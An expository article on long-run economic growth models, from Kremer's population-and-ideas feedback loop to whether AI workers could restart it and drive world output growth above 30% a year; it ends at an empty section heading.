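# Whether AI would restore an old feedback loop in economic growth or start a new growth regime

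## Growth rates, ideas and population

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. For most of history, GWP grew faster as it got larger. This acceleration stopped in the twentieth century. Researchers who study very long-run growth disagree about why it stopped and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would restart it.

Annual growth in gross world product first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, according to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If a third had followed, with the time shortened in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and the world economy would have been growing at 30% a year before 1950. That did not happen, and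 the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The thresholds are less precise than they look. Davidson took them from the data series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. For the distant past, that series is little more than a guess at the population multiplied by a subsistence income. Its figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The series shows growth of about 0.035% a year in the millennium after 5000 BCE and already 0.31% in the eleventh century. Output was flat in the thirteenth century, fell slightly in the fourteenth and grew by 0.37% a year in the fifteenth. The series also puts the last threshold later than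 Davidson does, since growth averaged 2.1% between 1870 and 1913 and first exceeded 3% after 1950.

Roodman adopts error margins of 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700. With margins this wide, growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500, as Davidson (2021) accepts in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. The evidence is much firmer for the later rise in growth, from about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820 to about 5% in the 1960s.

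Growth stopped rising earlier in the richest countries than in the world as a whole. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no upward trend. Growth in gross world product (GWP) kept rising until the 1960s because poorer countries were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. It has since fallen, to 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019 on Roodman's figures.

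### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. When growth is slow, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the growth rate. An economy growing at 0.03% a year doubles in roughly 2,300 years, and one growing at 3% doubles in about 23. The rule is a little less accurate at high rates, giving 2.3 years for 30% growth when the actual doubling time is 2.6.

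Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950. Davidson points out that this would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

GWP is also the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can grow because there are more people or because people are richer. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and GWP grew mostly because the population grew.

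A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate is constant, so it always takes the same time to double. It grows superexponentially when that rate keeps rising. The best-known form of superexponential growth is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the quantity's size. The table compares a quantity that doubles every 20 years with one that takes 20 years to double the first time and half as long for each doubling as for the one before.

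| Size | Exponential: year it reaches this size | Hyperbolic: year it reaches this size | Hyperbolic: length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 years |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 years |
| 8 | 60 | 35 | 5 years |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 | 2.5 years |
| 32 | 100 | 38.75 | 15 months |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 | 2 weeks |

The two quantities are equal at the start and again after 20 years, so those two points alone can't distinguish them. By its fourth doubling, the hyperbolic quantity is growing at 32% a year, which would count as explosive. Its doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on add up to 40 years, so it doubles infinitely many times before year 40, when the equation has no finite answer.

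One formula covers both columns. Write *Y* for output and *g* for its growth rate:

*g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and *B*, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If *B* is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, so growth is exponential. Any value above zero gives a hyperbola. The table's hyperbola has *B* = 1, so its growth rate doubles whenever its size does. Roodman fitted a version of this equation, with random shocks added, to GWP since 10,000 BCE and estimated *B* at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by a little under half.

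Without the shocks, the time left before output reaches infinity is 1 divided by (*B* × *g*). With *B* at 0.5, an economy growing at 1% a year would get there in 200 years. That is about the figure in *Historical economic growth trends*, a short study by the research group AI Impacts that used a different set of GWP estimates.

An infinite economy is impossible, which raises the question of how useful an equation that predicts one can be. Such equations have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Roodman's own fit also predicts infinite gross world product (GWP),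 with a median date of 2047.

No position in this debate requires believing that anything will actually grow to infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the hyperbola with the exponential curve, which often describes the start of a process very well but fails as the process nears some ceiling. A hyperbola can also describe growth well up to the point where it fails. If the hyperbola in the table stopped holding in year 38, the quantity would already have grown twentyfold.

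Roodman gives one reason why the prediction of infinite output by a particular date must fail. The equations treat innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. With any fixed delay, the equations give enormous but finite output. Something the model leaves out, whether delay, energy or raw materials, must therefore limit growth before that date, and the equ
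ation alone cannot be used to predict how large the economy will be when that happens.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares every 20 years grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date. Ord shows that a slight change to the growth equation, replacing the power of the quantity with the quantity times its logarithm, produces this pattern. So evidence that growth has accelerated is not enough to show that it is hyperbolic.

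### Ideas and increasing returns

A larger economy has no obvious reason to grow at a higher percentage rate. A country with twice the farms and twice the farmers might produce twice the food and grow at the same rate. The usual explanation for why it would grow faster is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Paul Romer brought this property to the centre of growth theory in 1990.

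Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Many factories can use the same design at once, but each needs its own machines. VoxEU's *New ideas about new ideas*, an article on Romer's work, gives the example of a chemical formula that can save any number of children each year without becoming scarcer.

If a firm builds an exact copy of its factory and hires a second workforce like the first, its output doubles, and nobody has to invent the product again. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples. The firm has doubled every input, including technology, and more than doubled its output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

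Growth accelerates quickly when an economy reinvests its output in the inputs that produce it. Roodman works through an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to every input. Labour, capital and skills have then doubled, and technology has doubled what they yield, so output is 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. After one more generation, output is 1,764.

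Output has multiplied by 4, then by 9, then by 49. If technology stays fixed at its starting level, the same economy produces 1, 2, 4 and 8 units and keeps doubling every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. The faster growth in the first case comes entirely from improving technology.

The example optimistically assumes that a unit of investment always buys the same amount of new technology. In practice, progress tends to get harder as technology advances. In the models Davidson reviewed, growth still accelerates for a wide range of plausible parameter values, but not if the difficulty rises very steeply.

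It also makes the generous assumption that all inputs can grow together. An input is accumulable if its stock rises faster when output is higher. Capital is accumulable in all the standard models, because people use part of what they produce to build more of it. Land is not, because a richer world has no more of it. When some inputs grow and another stays fixed, returns diminish. Davidson imagines giving laptops first to the workers who would gain most from them. The first billion laptops raise output and the second billion raise it somewhat less. After ten billion, more laptops add almost nothing because nobody is left to use them.

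Much therefore depends on whether labour is accumulable. In a society short of food it plausibly is, since more output feeds more people. Technology is then accumulable too, because more people have more ideas. This creates the ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, which supports more people, who find more ideas. Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993, and many later accounts of the long acceleration start from his model.

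### Falling fertility and the two views

The demographic transition is the change after which richer populations had fewer children. Gains such as a run of good harvests or a better plough led to a larger population before the transition, and to higher incomes and longer schooling after it. Davidson dates the transition in developed countries to about 1880. It came much later for the world as a whole. According to Roodman, the average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

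Extra output no longer brought extra workers, a change that is easy to miss because population kept growing throughout. Labour was therefore no longer accumulable, and in most of the models that Davidson examined, capital and technology cannot keep growth accelerating unless labour is accumulable too.

AI Impacts leaves open whether growth used to accelerate because the economy was getting larger or because the population was. If population growth drove the acceleration, falling fertility would explain the marked slowdown in the twentieth century. If a larger economy was enough, something else must have caused the slowdown.

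The restored-loop view is that if AI systems could do the work people do, including research, more output could again lead to more labour, in the form of more computers running more AI. Davidson and others who hold this view expect growth to resume the acceleration that the demographic transition interrupted.

The new-regime view is that growth has come in distinct periods, each with its own mechanism and growth rate. Farming began one regime and industry another. AI would begin the next, and the earlier trend would not determine how fast it grew. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of gross world product as a series of these periods, which he calls growth modes.

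The two views could differ on the past, the cause, the speed or the date, and agreement on one does not settle the others. On the past, they could differ over whether growth climbed along one rough curve or went up in steps. Someone who accepts the steps may still think that the ideas feedback loop helped to cause them. Davidson, for example, gives the loop an important role while accepting that major structural changes happened around the industrial revolution. On speed, a restored loop implies a growth rate that keeps rising from wherever it starts, while a new regime implies a jump to a new rate that then roughly holds. Either could push world growth past 30% a year. The loop cannot be restored until AI can replace human workers across most of the economy, whereas Hanson used the pattern of earlier regimes to estimate when the next would begin.

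## How population growth and new ideas fed each other until fertility fell

The restored-loop view depends on an account of the centuries before fertility fell, and three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois supplied an early piece of it. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) jokingly forecast an infinite population for 13 November 2026, but their underlying argument was serious. They suggested that when creatures can communicate, their population may grow faster as it gets larger. People can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may keep its members safer and better fed. Biologists had usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

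They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

*N* = 179 billion / *τ*^0.99

Here *N* is the population and *τ* is the number of years left until late 2026. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population nearly doubles each time *τ* halves. The yearly growth rate is 99% divided by *τ*, so about 1% with a century to go and 10% with a decade to go. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The engineers calculated that someone using population figures from Charlemagne's time could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and someone using figures from Napoleon's time could have predicted it to within 30.

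That Friday has passed. World population was 8.06 billion in mid-2023, according to World Bank data used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). Growth of a little under 1% a year implies about 8.3 billion people in November 2026. The formula gives 54 billion people for mid-2023, with growth of 29% a year.

The curve stayed close to actual population for a surprisingly long time. The table compares the two, using figures up to 1990 from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and Yakovenko's figure for 2023.

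| Year | Formula of 1960 (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

In 1994 population was still higher than the formula predicted, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, an abstract for a mathematics meeting. But the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula gave 1.6%, and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when it gave 2.4%. Yakovenko's hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, fits the data from about 1700 to 2000, after which population fell below the curve. Yakovenko expects population to peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion, a level it has probably passed already.

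A good fit alone is not an explanation, and "coalitions against nature" is vague about what a larger population does better. The economist Simon Kuznets gave a more definite answer in the same year, arguing that a larger population contains more geniuses and that everybody can use their discoveries.

### Kremer's derivation

Ronald Lee, a demographer, combined that idea with Malthus's in 1988. In Lee's model, people produce output from technology and a fixed stock of natural resources. Population grows faster when output per person is higher, and technology grows faster when there are more people. The equations Lee chose allow growth to accelerate without reaching infinity at a finite date, as with the quantity that squares every 20 years. Lee also followed the economist Ester Boserup in supposing that crowding forces people to adopt better methods. Kremer found this hard to reconcile with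 history, because incomes and the pace of invention have risen together, and richer people should feel less pressure to invent. Kremer's model instead relies only on the number of potential inventors.

It begins with production. Write *Y* for output, *A* for the level of technology, *P* for population and *c* for land's share of output. The amount of land never changes, so it drops out of the equation:

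*Y* = *A* × *P*^(1 − *c*)

Suppose land's share is one third. If the population doubles while technology stays the same, output rises by only 59%, because twice as many people work the same land. Income per person, which is *A* × *P*^(−*c*), falls by 21%.

The next step comes from Malthus. When income is above subsistence, more children survive and the population grows. When income is below it, the population shrinks. Kremer simplifies by assuming that this happens at once, so that income is always at its subsistence level, *m*. Setting income equal to *m* and solving for population gives:

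*P* = (*A* / *m*)^(1/*c*)

If land's share, *c*, is one third, doubling technology supports eight times as many people. Population's growth rate equals technology's growth rate divided by *c*, so here population grows three times as fast as technology.

The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population:

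growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *P*

The constant *θ* measures how inventive each person is. Dividing by *c* gives the result:

growth rate of *P* = (*θ* / *c*) × *P*

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, which is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1. Since income per person is constant, gross world product (GWP) grows at the same rate as population, so it also grows hyperbolically. In Kremer's regressions, each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to yearly population growth.

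Kremer argues that ideas spread between countries, so the relevant population in this model is everyone whose inventions can eventually reach a place, however slowly. This is his reply to the apparent problem that China and India were long the most populous countries but not the most inventive in recent centuries. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is far richer, because Belgians can use technology from everywhere.

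Poverty might also make people less inventive. A baby boom that lowers incomes could then reduce total invention, but with land's share at one third, this would happen only if inventiveness per person rises faster than the cube of income. Even then, Kremer's conclusion still holds over the long run, because better technology raises the population while income stays at subsistence. Kremer claims the loop only for the whole connected world over a very long time, and accepts that institutions may matter more than population in comparisons between countries or over short periods.

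### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer then relaxes the assumption about invention, following the economist Charles Jones. In the general version:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *P*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* describes how progress changes when more people look for ideas at once. At 1, twice as many people make twice the progress. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if they learn from each other and specialise, as Kuznets thought people did in cities. The exponent *β* measures diminishing returns to research. At zero, each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. At 1, each adds a fixed amount, so the percentage improvement shrinks as technology advances.

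While income stays at subsistence, technology is proportional to *P*^*c*. Substituting that for *A* leaves an equation in population alone:

growth rate of *P* is proportional to *P*^(*λ* − *β* × *c*)

Growth accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β* times *c*. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if *λ* is smaller, growth slows as the population rises.

The condition depends on land's share because that share determines how much harder research has become by the time the population has doubled. When land's share is small, a small improvement in technology is enough to feed twice as many people. The number of inventors has then doubled, while the next idea is only slightly harder to find.

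How demanding this is depends on *β* and land's share. With *λ* and *β* both at 1, the exponent on population is 0.67 if land's share is a third, and 0.9 if it is a tenth. Modern estimates of *β* are much higher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate it at 3.1 for the United States since 1930. At that value the exponent is still 0.69 with a land share of a tenth, but −0.03 with a share of a third, in which case growth does not accelerate.

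So acceleration is less automatic than in the simple derivation. Kremer calls a third a generous estimate of land's share, because landlords usually took less than half the crop under sharecropping and even very poor economies do some work off the land. Kremer uses a tenth as an example in a version of the model where people also accumulate capital. Roodman reaches a similar conclusion with a model that has four growing inputs and a land share of a tenth. Growth in that model can accelerate as long as *β* is below 10, and Roodman recalculates the figure from Bloom and colleagues as 4.0 for that model. Nobody has measured *β* for the Bronze Age, and a value from twentieth-century research may be a poor guide to it.

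Kremer rules out the explanation that growth accelerated only because each technological advance made the next one easier, regardless of the number of people. Under that explanation, *λ* in the equation would be zero and *β* negative. With land's share at a third, *β* would have to be about −3 to match the history of population. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so with that value its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but no such increase occurred.

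### Roodman's random process

Roodman's paper applies the same logic to GWP and adds chance. It dates from June 2020, though it only reached the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and its data stop in 2019. The model has a single variable, output, and three things change it from one moment to the next:

- People reinvest part of output in whatever makes them productive. This adds *s* × *Y*^(1 + *B*), which is the hyperbolic part.
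- Productive capacity wears out, or people forget how to do things, in proportion to output.
- Random shocks push output up or down, and their size grows with output.

In this model, a shock affects later growth. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, the economy is smaller and grows more slowly for all that time. Kremer's regressions treated the error in each interval as independent of the others, although the intervals ran from a decade to hundreds of thousands of years. Roodman builds intervals of any length out of the same tiny steps, so the same rules apply to a decade and a millennium. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, Kremer's method produced estimates of *B* that varied nearly three times as much as those from his own.

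The preferred estimate of *B*, 0.55, has a standard error of 0.05 and rests on data at ten-year intervals after 1950. Roodman mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because that avoids the period when language emerged, which probably changed how people accumulated technology. Ten-year intervals reduce the influence of short-term ups and downs, which can make growth look less responsive to size than it is. Other choices give different answers:

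| Data begin in | Data after 1950 | Estimate of *B* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The estimates range from 0.43 to 0.63, so the choice of data matters more than the standard error suggests. Shifting all the gross world product figures down or up by their margins of error moves the preferred estimate to 0.49 or 0.62. All these estimates are well above zero.

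If income had stayed at subsistence throughout, *B* would equal Kremer's exponent, *λ* − *β* × *c*. With *λ* at 1 and land's share, *c*, at a third, a *B* of 0.55 would imply a *β* of 1.35. This translation is rough because output has grown much faster than population for the past two centuries. Kremer fitted population instead of output, up to 1960, and got an exponent of 1.22.

Because of the wearing-out term, an economy below a certain size loses capacity faster than it adds any and usually dwindles away, while one above that size usually takes off. In Roodman's preferred version of the model, which starts in 10,000 BCE, take-off is all but certain. But when Roodman fits the model to data going back to a million years BCE, it gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. Either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out something that kept small populations going. Roodman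 thinks it surely leaves things out, and points to Malthus's mechanism, which a one-variable model cannot contain. Having only one variable, the model also cannot represent a fall in fertility, and it fits the same equation to the years before and after the fall.

### When output no longer brings more people

Suppose now that the number of researchers grows at its own pace, whatever happens to output. The equation for technology stays the same, with research effort, *R*, in place of population:

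growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Let research effort grow at a steady rate *n*. Technology can grow steadily only if the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. That happens when *λ* times *n* equals *β* times the growth rate of technology, so:

steady growth rate of *A* = *λ* × *n* / *β*

If technology grows faster than this, new ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers increases, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, growth picks up. This is semi-endogenous growth, in which steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers once and then holding it constant raises growth only temporarily. A larger population meant faster growth under the old loop, but here growth eventually stops if the population stops growing, however large it is.

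Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in the United States as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, this effort has grown by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity, meaning the growth in technology per unit of effort, has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. The growth rate of technology equals effort times productivity, so it has fallen to 23/41, or about 56%, of its earlier level.

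With *λ* at 1, research productivity falls at *β* times the growth rate of technology. A fall of 5.1% a year and a *β* of 3.1 imply that technology grew by about 1.6% a year on average. The steady rate is the growth rate of research effort, 4.3%, divided by 3.1, or 1.4%. Average growth was above the steady rate, so growth should have been slowing, and it was. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, the steady rate would be 0.3%.

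Research effort has grown several times faster than the population, largely because a rising share of people work in research, and that share has a ceiling. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of an earlier version of the study, reports that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. It also reports that doubling the density of transistors on computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many people as in the early 1970s.

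The same shift in the share of researchers helps explain a puzzle Roodman raises. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. If population growth drives technology, income growth should have slowed, but it need not have slowed if research effort kept growing faster than the population. The gap between those two growth rates also explains why Kremer's value of *β* is so much lower than Bloom and colleagues' value. Kremer used population growth of 1% a year in place of growth in research effort, assumed that technology grew by 2%, and required the historical exponent to be 1. Those conditions give a *λ* of 1.2 and a *β* of 0.6.

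A newer study of 45 years of patents by US firms disputes the idea that inventions are getting scarcer. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), patents per unit of research input have risen, and firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in output per worker. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can patent smaller and smaller steps. *β* measures how much research it takes to raise productivity, whatever the reason, but the reason would matter for a forecast. If good ideas are plentiful and something else stops them from raising output, removing that obstacle could restore growth in a way that hiring more researchers could not.

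### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's simple model, the population grows as soon as there is food for more people. In a fuller version, population growth depends on income. The population shrinks when people are starving and grows faster as they eat better, but past a certain income its growth slows because parents have fewer children.

In this version, the loop eventually causes its own end. As technology improves faster, the population must grow faster to keep income per person from rising. But the population grows faster only if people are somewhat better off, so income rises slowly. At some point, technology improves too quickly for even the fastest possible population growth to keep up. Income then rises more quickly and passes the level at which people start having fewer children, so population growth falls.

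Growth would have stopped accelerating even if parents had gone on having as many children as they could, because biology limits how fast a population can grow. Once the population reached its maximum growth rate, technology's growth rate would have settled at *λ* times that maximum, divided by *β*. Falling fertility ended the acceleration sooner and at a lower growth rate.

Two later models cover the whole period, including the fall in fertility, but differ on what causes that fall. Jones published one in 2001 and fitted it to population and income since 25,000 BCE. In this model, fertility falls as people get richer, so the demographic transition arrives when income is high enough. The share of people doing research also rises around the industrial revolution, which speeds up technological progress. Jones set *β* at about 0.5, far below the later estimate for the United States. After the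 transition, the model follows the semi-endogenous formula almost exactly.

In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, rapid technological change triggers the fall in fertility by making education worth more. Parents respond by having fewer children and schooling them for longer. The process is partly self-correcting, because faster growth lowers fertility, which slows growth, and slower growth raises fertility again.

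The two models also make different predictions about what happens if the population levels off. In Jones's model, the growth rate would fall towards zero. Galor and Weil's model ends up close to Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which *β* is zero and a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. The evidence that research is getting less productive supports Jones's model, and Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that growing population ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century or so. But Davidson is also wary of relying too heavily on either model, because both are complicated and economists designed them to reproduce a history they already knew, including the fall in fertility.

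Scott Alexander popularized this account in 2019 with "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The singularity is the date at which a hyperbolic growth curve would reach infinity. Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double, from ancient times onwards, and the points fall close to a straight line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960, the points depart from this line and doubling times stop shrinking.

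Alexander credits von Foerster with the theory that people make inventions and inventions feed people, but that theory is Lee's and Kremer's. He also says that population left its hyperbolic path in 1961, when it was growing faster than the formula required. His explanation is still the one in the economic models. Rich societies have built machines to do much of the work that extra people would once have done, but, as he puts it, "tractors can't invent things".

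## The case that AI labour would restart the old loop

An AI system that did research could invent things, unlike a tractor, and factories could produce more such systems. Davidson imagines Google announcing an AI robot that can do any human worker's job at lower cost. The labour supply would then be people plus robots. Firms could spend part of their output on more robots, as they now do on machinery, so extra output would bring extra labour. Labour could then be accumulated again, and growth accelerated the last time that was true.

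Davidson compares three periods:

| Period | What extra output leads to | Is labour accumulable? | Growth of gross world product (GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | More people, who find more ideas | Yes | Keeps rising |
| 1880 to now | Richer people, who find more ideas | No | Roughly constant |
| With AI workers | More AI systems, which find more ideas | Yes | Keeps rising (predicted) |

The middle row is a simplification, since world growth kept rising until the 1960s, but much of the argument depends on it because it lets one mechanism explain both why growth accelerated and why the acceleration stopped. Roodman's equation, for example, implies growth of about 7% for 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson doesn't count this miss against the loop, since the equation doesn't account for the fall in fertility. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that growth since 1880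 can't confirm that the loop would come back.

AI workers would also avoid the limits that biology and falling fertility placed on the human loop, because an economy can build machines as fast as it can pay for them.

Davidson argues that growth of 30%, after a century of 2% or 3%, would be a return to an older pattern. Labour grew with output for thousands of years, and the period since 1880 is the exception, so in his words "this time will be the same". He accepts that this time would differ from the past century, because the returns to AI research would have to be much greater than the average returns to research over that period.

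That reply will persuade only people who already believe that the loop drove the earlier acceleration. It also doesn't explain how AI could produce growth that high, when even China's catch-up growth never stayed above 10% for long. Davidson answers that someone in 1750, who had never seen world growth above 0.3%, could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3%.

### The growth condition with AI workers

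Kremer's population model needs only one change to describe AI workers. Write *X* for the combined stock of AI workers and machines, and suppose it has become so large that human labour makes little difference. As before, *c* is the share of output due to land and other resources that nobody can make more of:

*Y* = *A* × *X*^(1 − *c*)

Technology improves as it did in the population model, with *X* in place of the number of people:

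growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *X*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The change is in where the workers come from. Suppose the economy invests a fixed share of its output, *s*, in building more of them, and ignore wear and tear:

growth rate of *X* = *s* × *Y* / *X* = *s* × *A* × *X*^(−*c*)

The AI workforce grows faster when each AI worker produces more. Better technology raises output per worker, but adding workers to the same land lowers it.

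Imagine that the two effects exactly cancel, so that *A* rises in step with *X*^*c*. Output per worker is then constant, and so is the growth rate of the workforce. Putting *X*^*c* in place of *A* in the research equation shows what happens next:

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *X*^(*λ* − *β* × *c*)

As with population, the outcome depends on whether *λ* is greater than *β* times *c*. If it is, technological progress speeds up as the workforce grows and more than offsets the crowding, so output per worker rises, the workforce grows faster, and growth accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, technology doesn't keep up with the crowding and growth slows.

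Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, reach an equivalent condition, and note that replacing capital with people turns their equations into Kremer's. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express the same condition in terms of fixed resources' share of output. Under Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast research gets harder, growth accelerates as long as that share is below 32%. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources today at under 5%, well below that threshold, so the condition holds.

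How strongly growth accelerates is another matter. On the accelerating path, the growth rates of technology and of the workforce rise together, and solving for that path gives:

growth rate is proportional to *X*^((*λ* − *β* × *c*) / (1 + *β*))

In an illustrative calculation using a *λ* of 1 and the *β* of 3.1 from twentieth-century American research, the exponent on the number of AI workers is 0.24 if fixed resources don't matter and 0.17 if their share is a tenth. The scale exponent *B*, which applies to output, is lower, at 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, because output grows somewhat faster than the workforce.

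The exponent in the population model was 0.69 for the same *β* and a share of a tenth. The exponents differ because Kremer assumed that population adjusts to output at once, whereas AI workers take time to build. In Kremer's model, technology therefore rises by only 7% while the population doubles, which makes research about 24% harder. In the model with AI workers, technology keeps improving while the economy saves up to build more researchers, so by the time the workforce has doubled, technology is 20% better and research is 78% harder. Doubling the workforce therefore raises the growth rate by 12%, compared with 61% in Kremer's model.

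Real populations took generations to respond to a better harvest, so part of this gap comes from Kremer's simplification. Even so, growth accelerates slowly when *B* is 0.20. An economy that started at 3% growth would have to double in size 17 times to reach 30% growth, which would take about 150 years. With Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55, it would take six doublings and about 55 years.

So restarting the loop would not by itself bring explosive growth soon. The timing also depends on the growth rate when the loop restarts. In the equation for *X*, that rate is determined by how much an AI worker produces compared with what it costs to build. If AI workers quickly earned back their cost, growth would jump as soon as they existed and then accelerate.

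### AI as a form of capital

This jump appears even in models without an ideas feedback loop. AI systems are a form of capital. In standard models, growth from capital alone runs out once the economy has more machines than its workers can use, as with Davidson's laptops.

How soon it runs out depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. When the elasticity is below 1, a given number of workers can produce only so much, however many machines they have. Output has no such limit when the elasticity is above 1, because enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers. Trammell and Korinek put today's value at no more than 1, but advanced AI could raise it.

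They illustrate the extreme case, in which machines can replace workers completely, with this equation:

*Y* = *A* × *K* + *B* × *L*

In this equation only, *B* stands for the productivity of human labour, *L*. *K* is the stock of capital, and *A* is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* is fixed, the stock of machines grows exponentially without any new inventions. If *A* rises, the machines might double in one year and triple in the next. The economist William Nordhaus analysed a similar case in which technology improves at a constant rate. In that model, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

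Land and other fixed resources change this result. If technology improves at a steady rate, Trammell and Korinek's formula for long-run growth, with a fixed human population, is:

growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share)

With technology improving by 1% a year and capital receiving a third of income, output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replaced labour and natural resources kept a 5% share of income, capital's share would be 95%, and output growth would rise to 20% a year and stay there. The new-regime view also predicts a jump to a new, roughly constant rate, so the AI-as-capital argument alone does not favour the restored-loop view. For growth to keep rising despite fixed resources, AI would have to speed up research as well.

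Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap AI workers would need to be. They hold technology and hardware prices constant and assume that software could match the efficiency of the human brain. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the AI equivalent of one average American worker costs less than this:

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

Here *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000 too, based on the price of AI chips and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The calculation therefore only just yields explosive growth at a saving rate typical of Western countries. It is also very sensitive to the guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, the economy would have to save everything it produced. If it needed a tenth as much, saving 4% would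 be enough.

People might also change how much they save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when income from machines and AI produces enough saving to pay for further automation. Trammell and Korinek report that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than those who live on income from capital. Total saving could therefore rise as income shifted from workers to owners. In their model without fixed resources, saving cannot fall enough to stop the acceleration under ordinary assumptions about how people trade present against future spending.

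Rising wages could lead to full automation even if AI workers never got cheaper. Suppose a robot able to do any job costs far more than a human worker. As the economy grows, wages rise while the robot's price stays the same, so eventually the robot costs less than the worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably arrive eventually if it is possible at any price, even if AI progress is slow.

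### Why partial automation may not be enough

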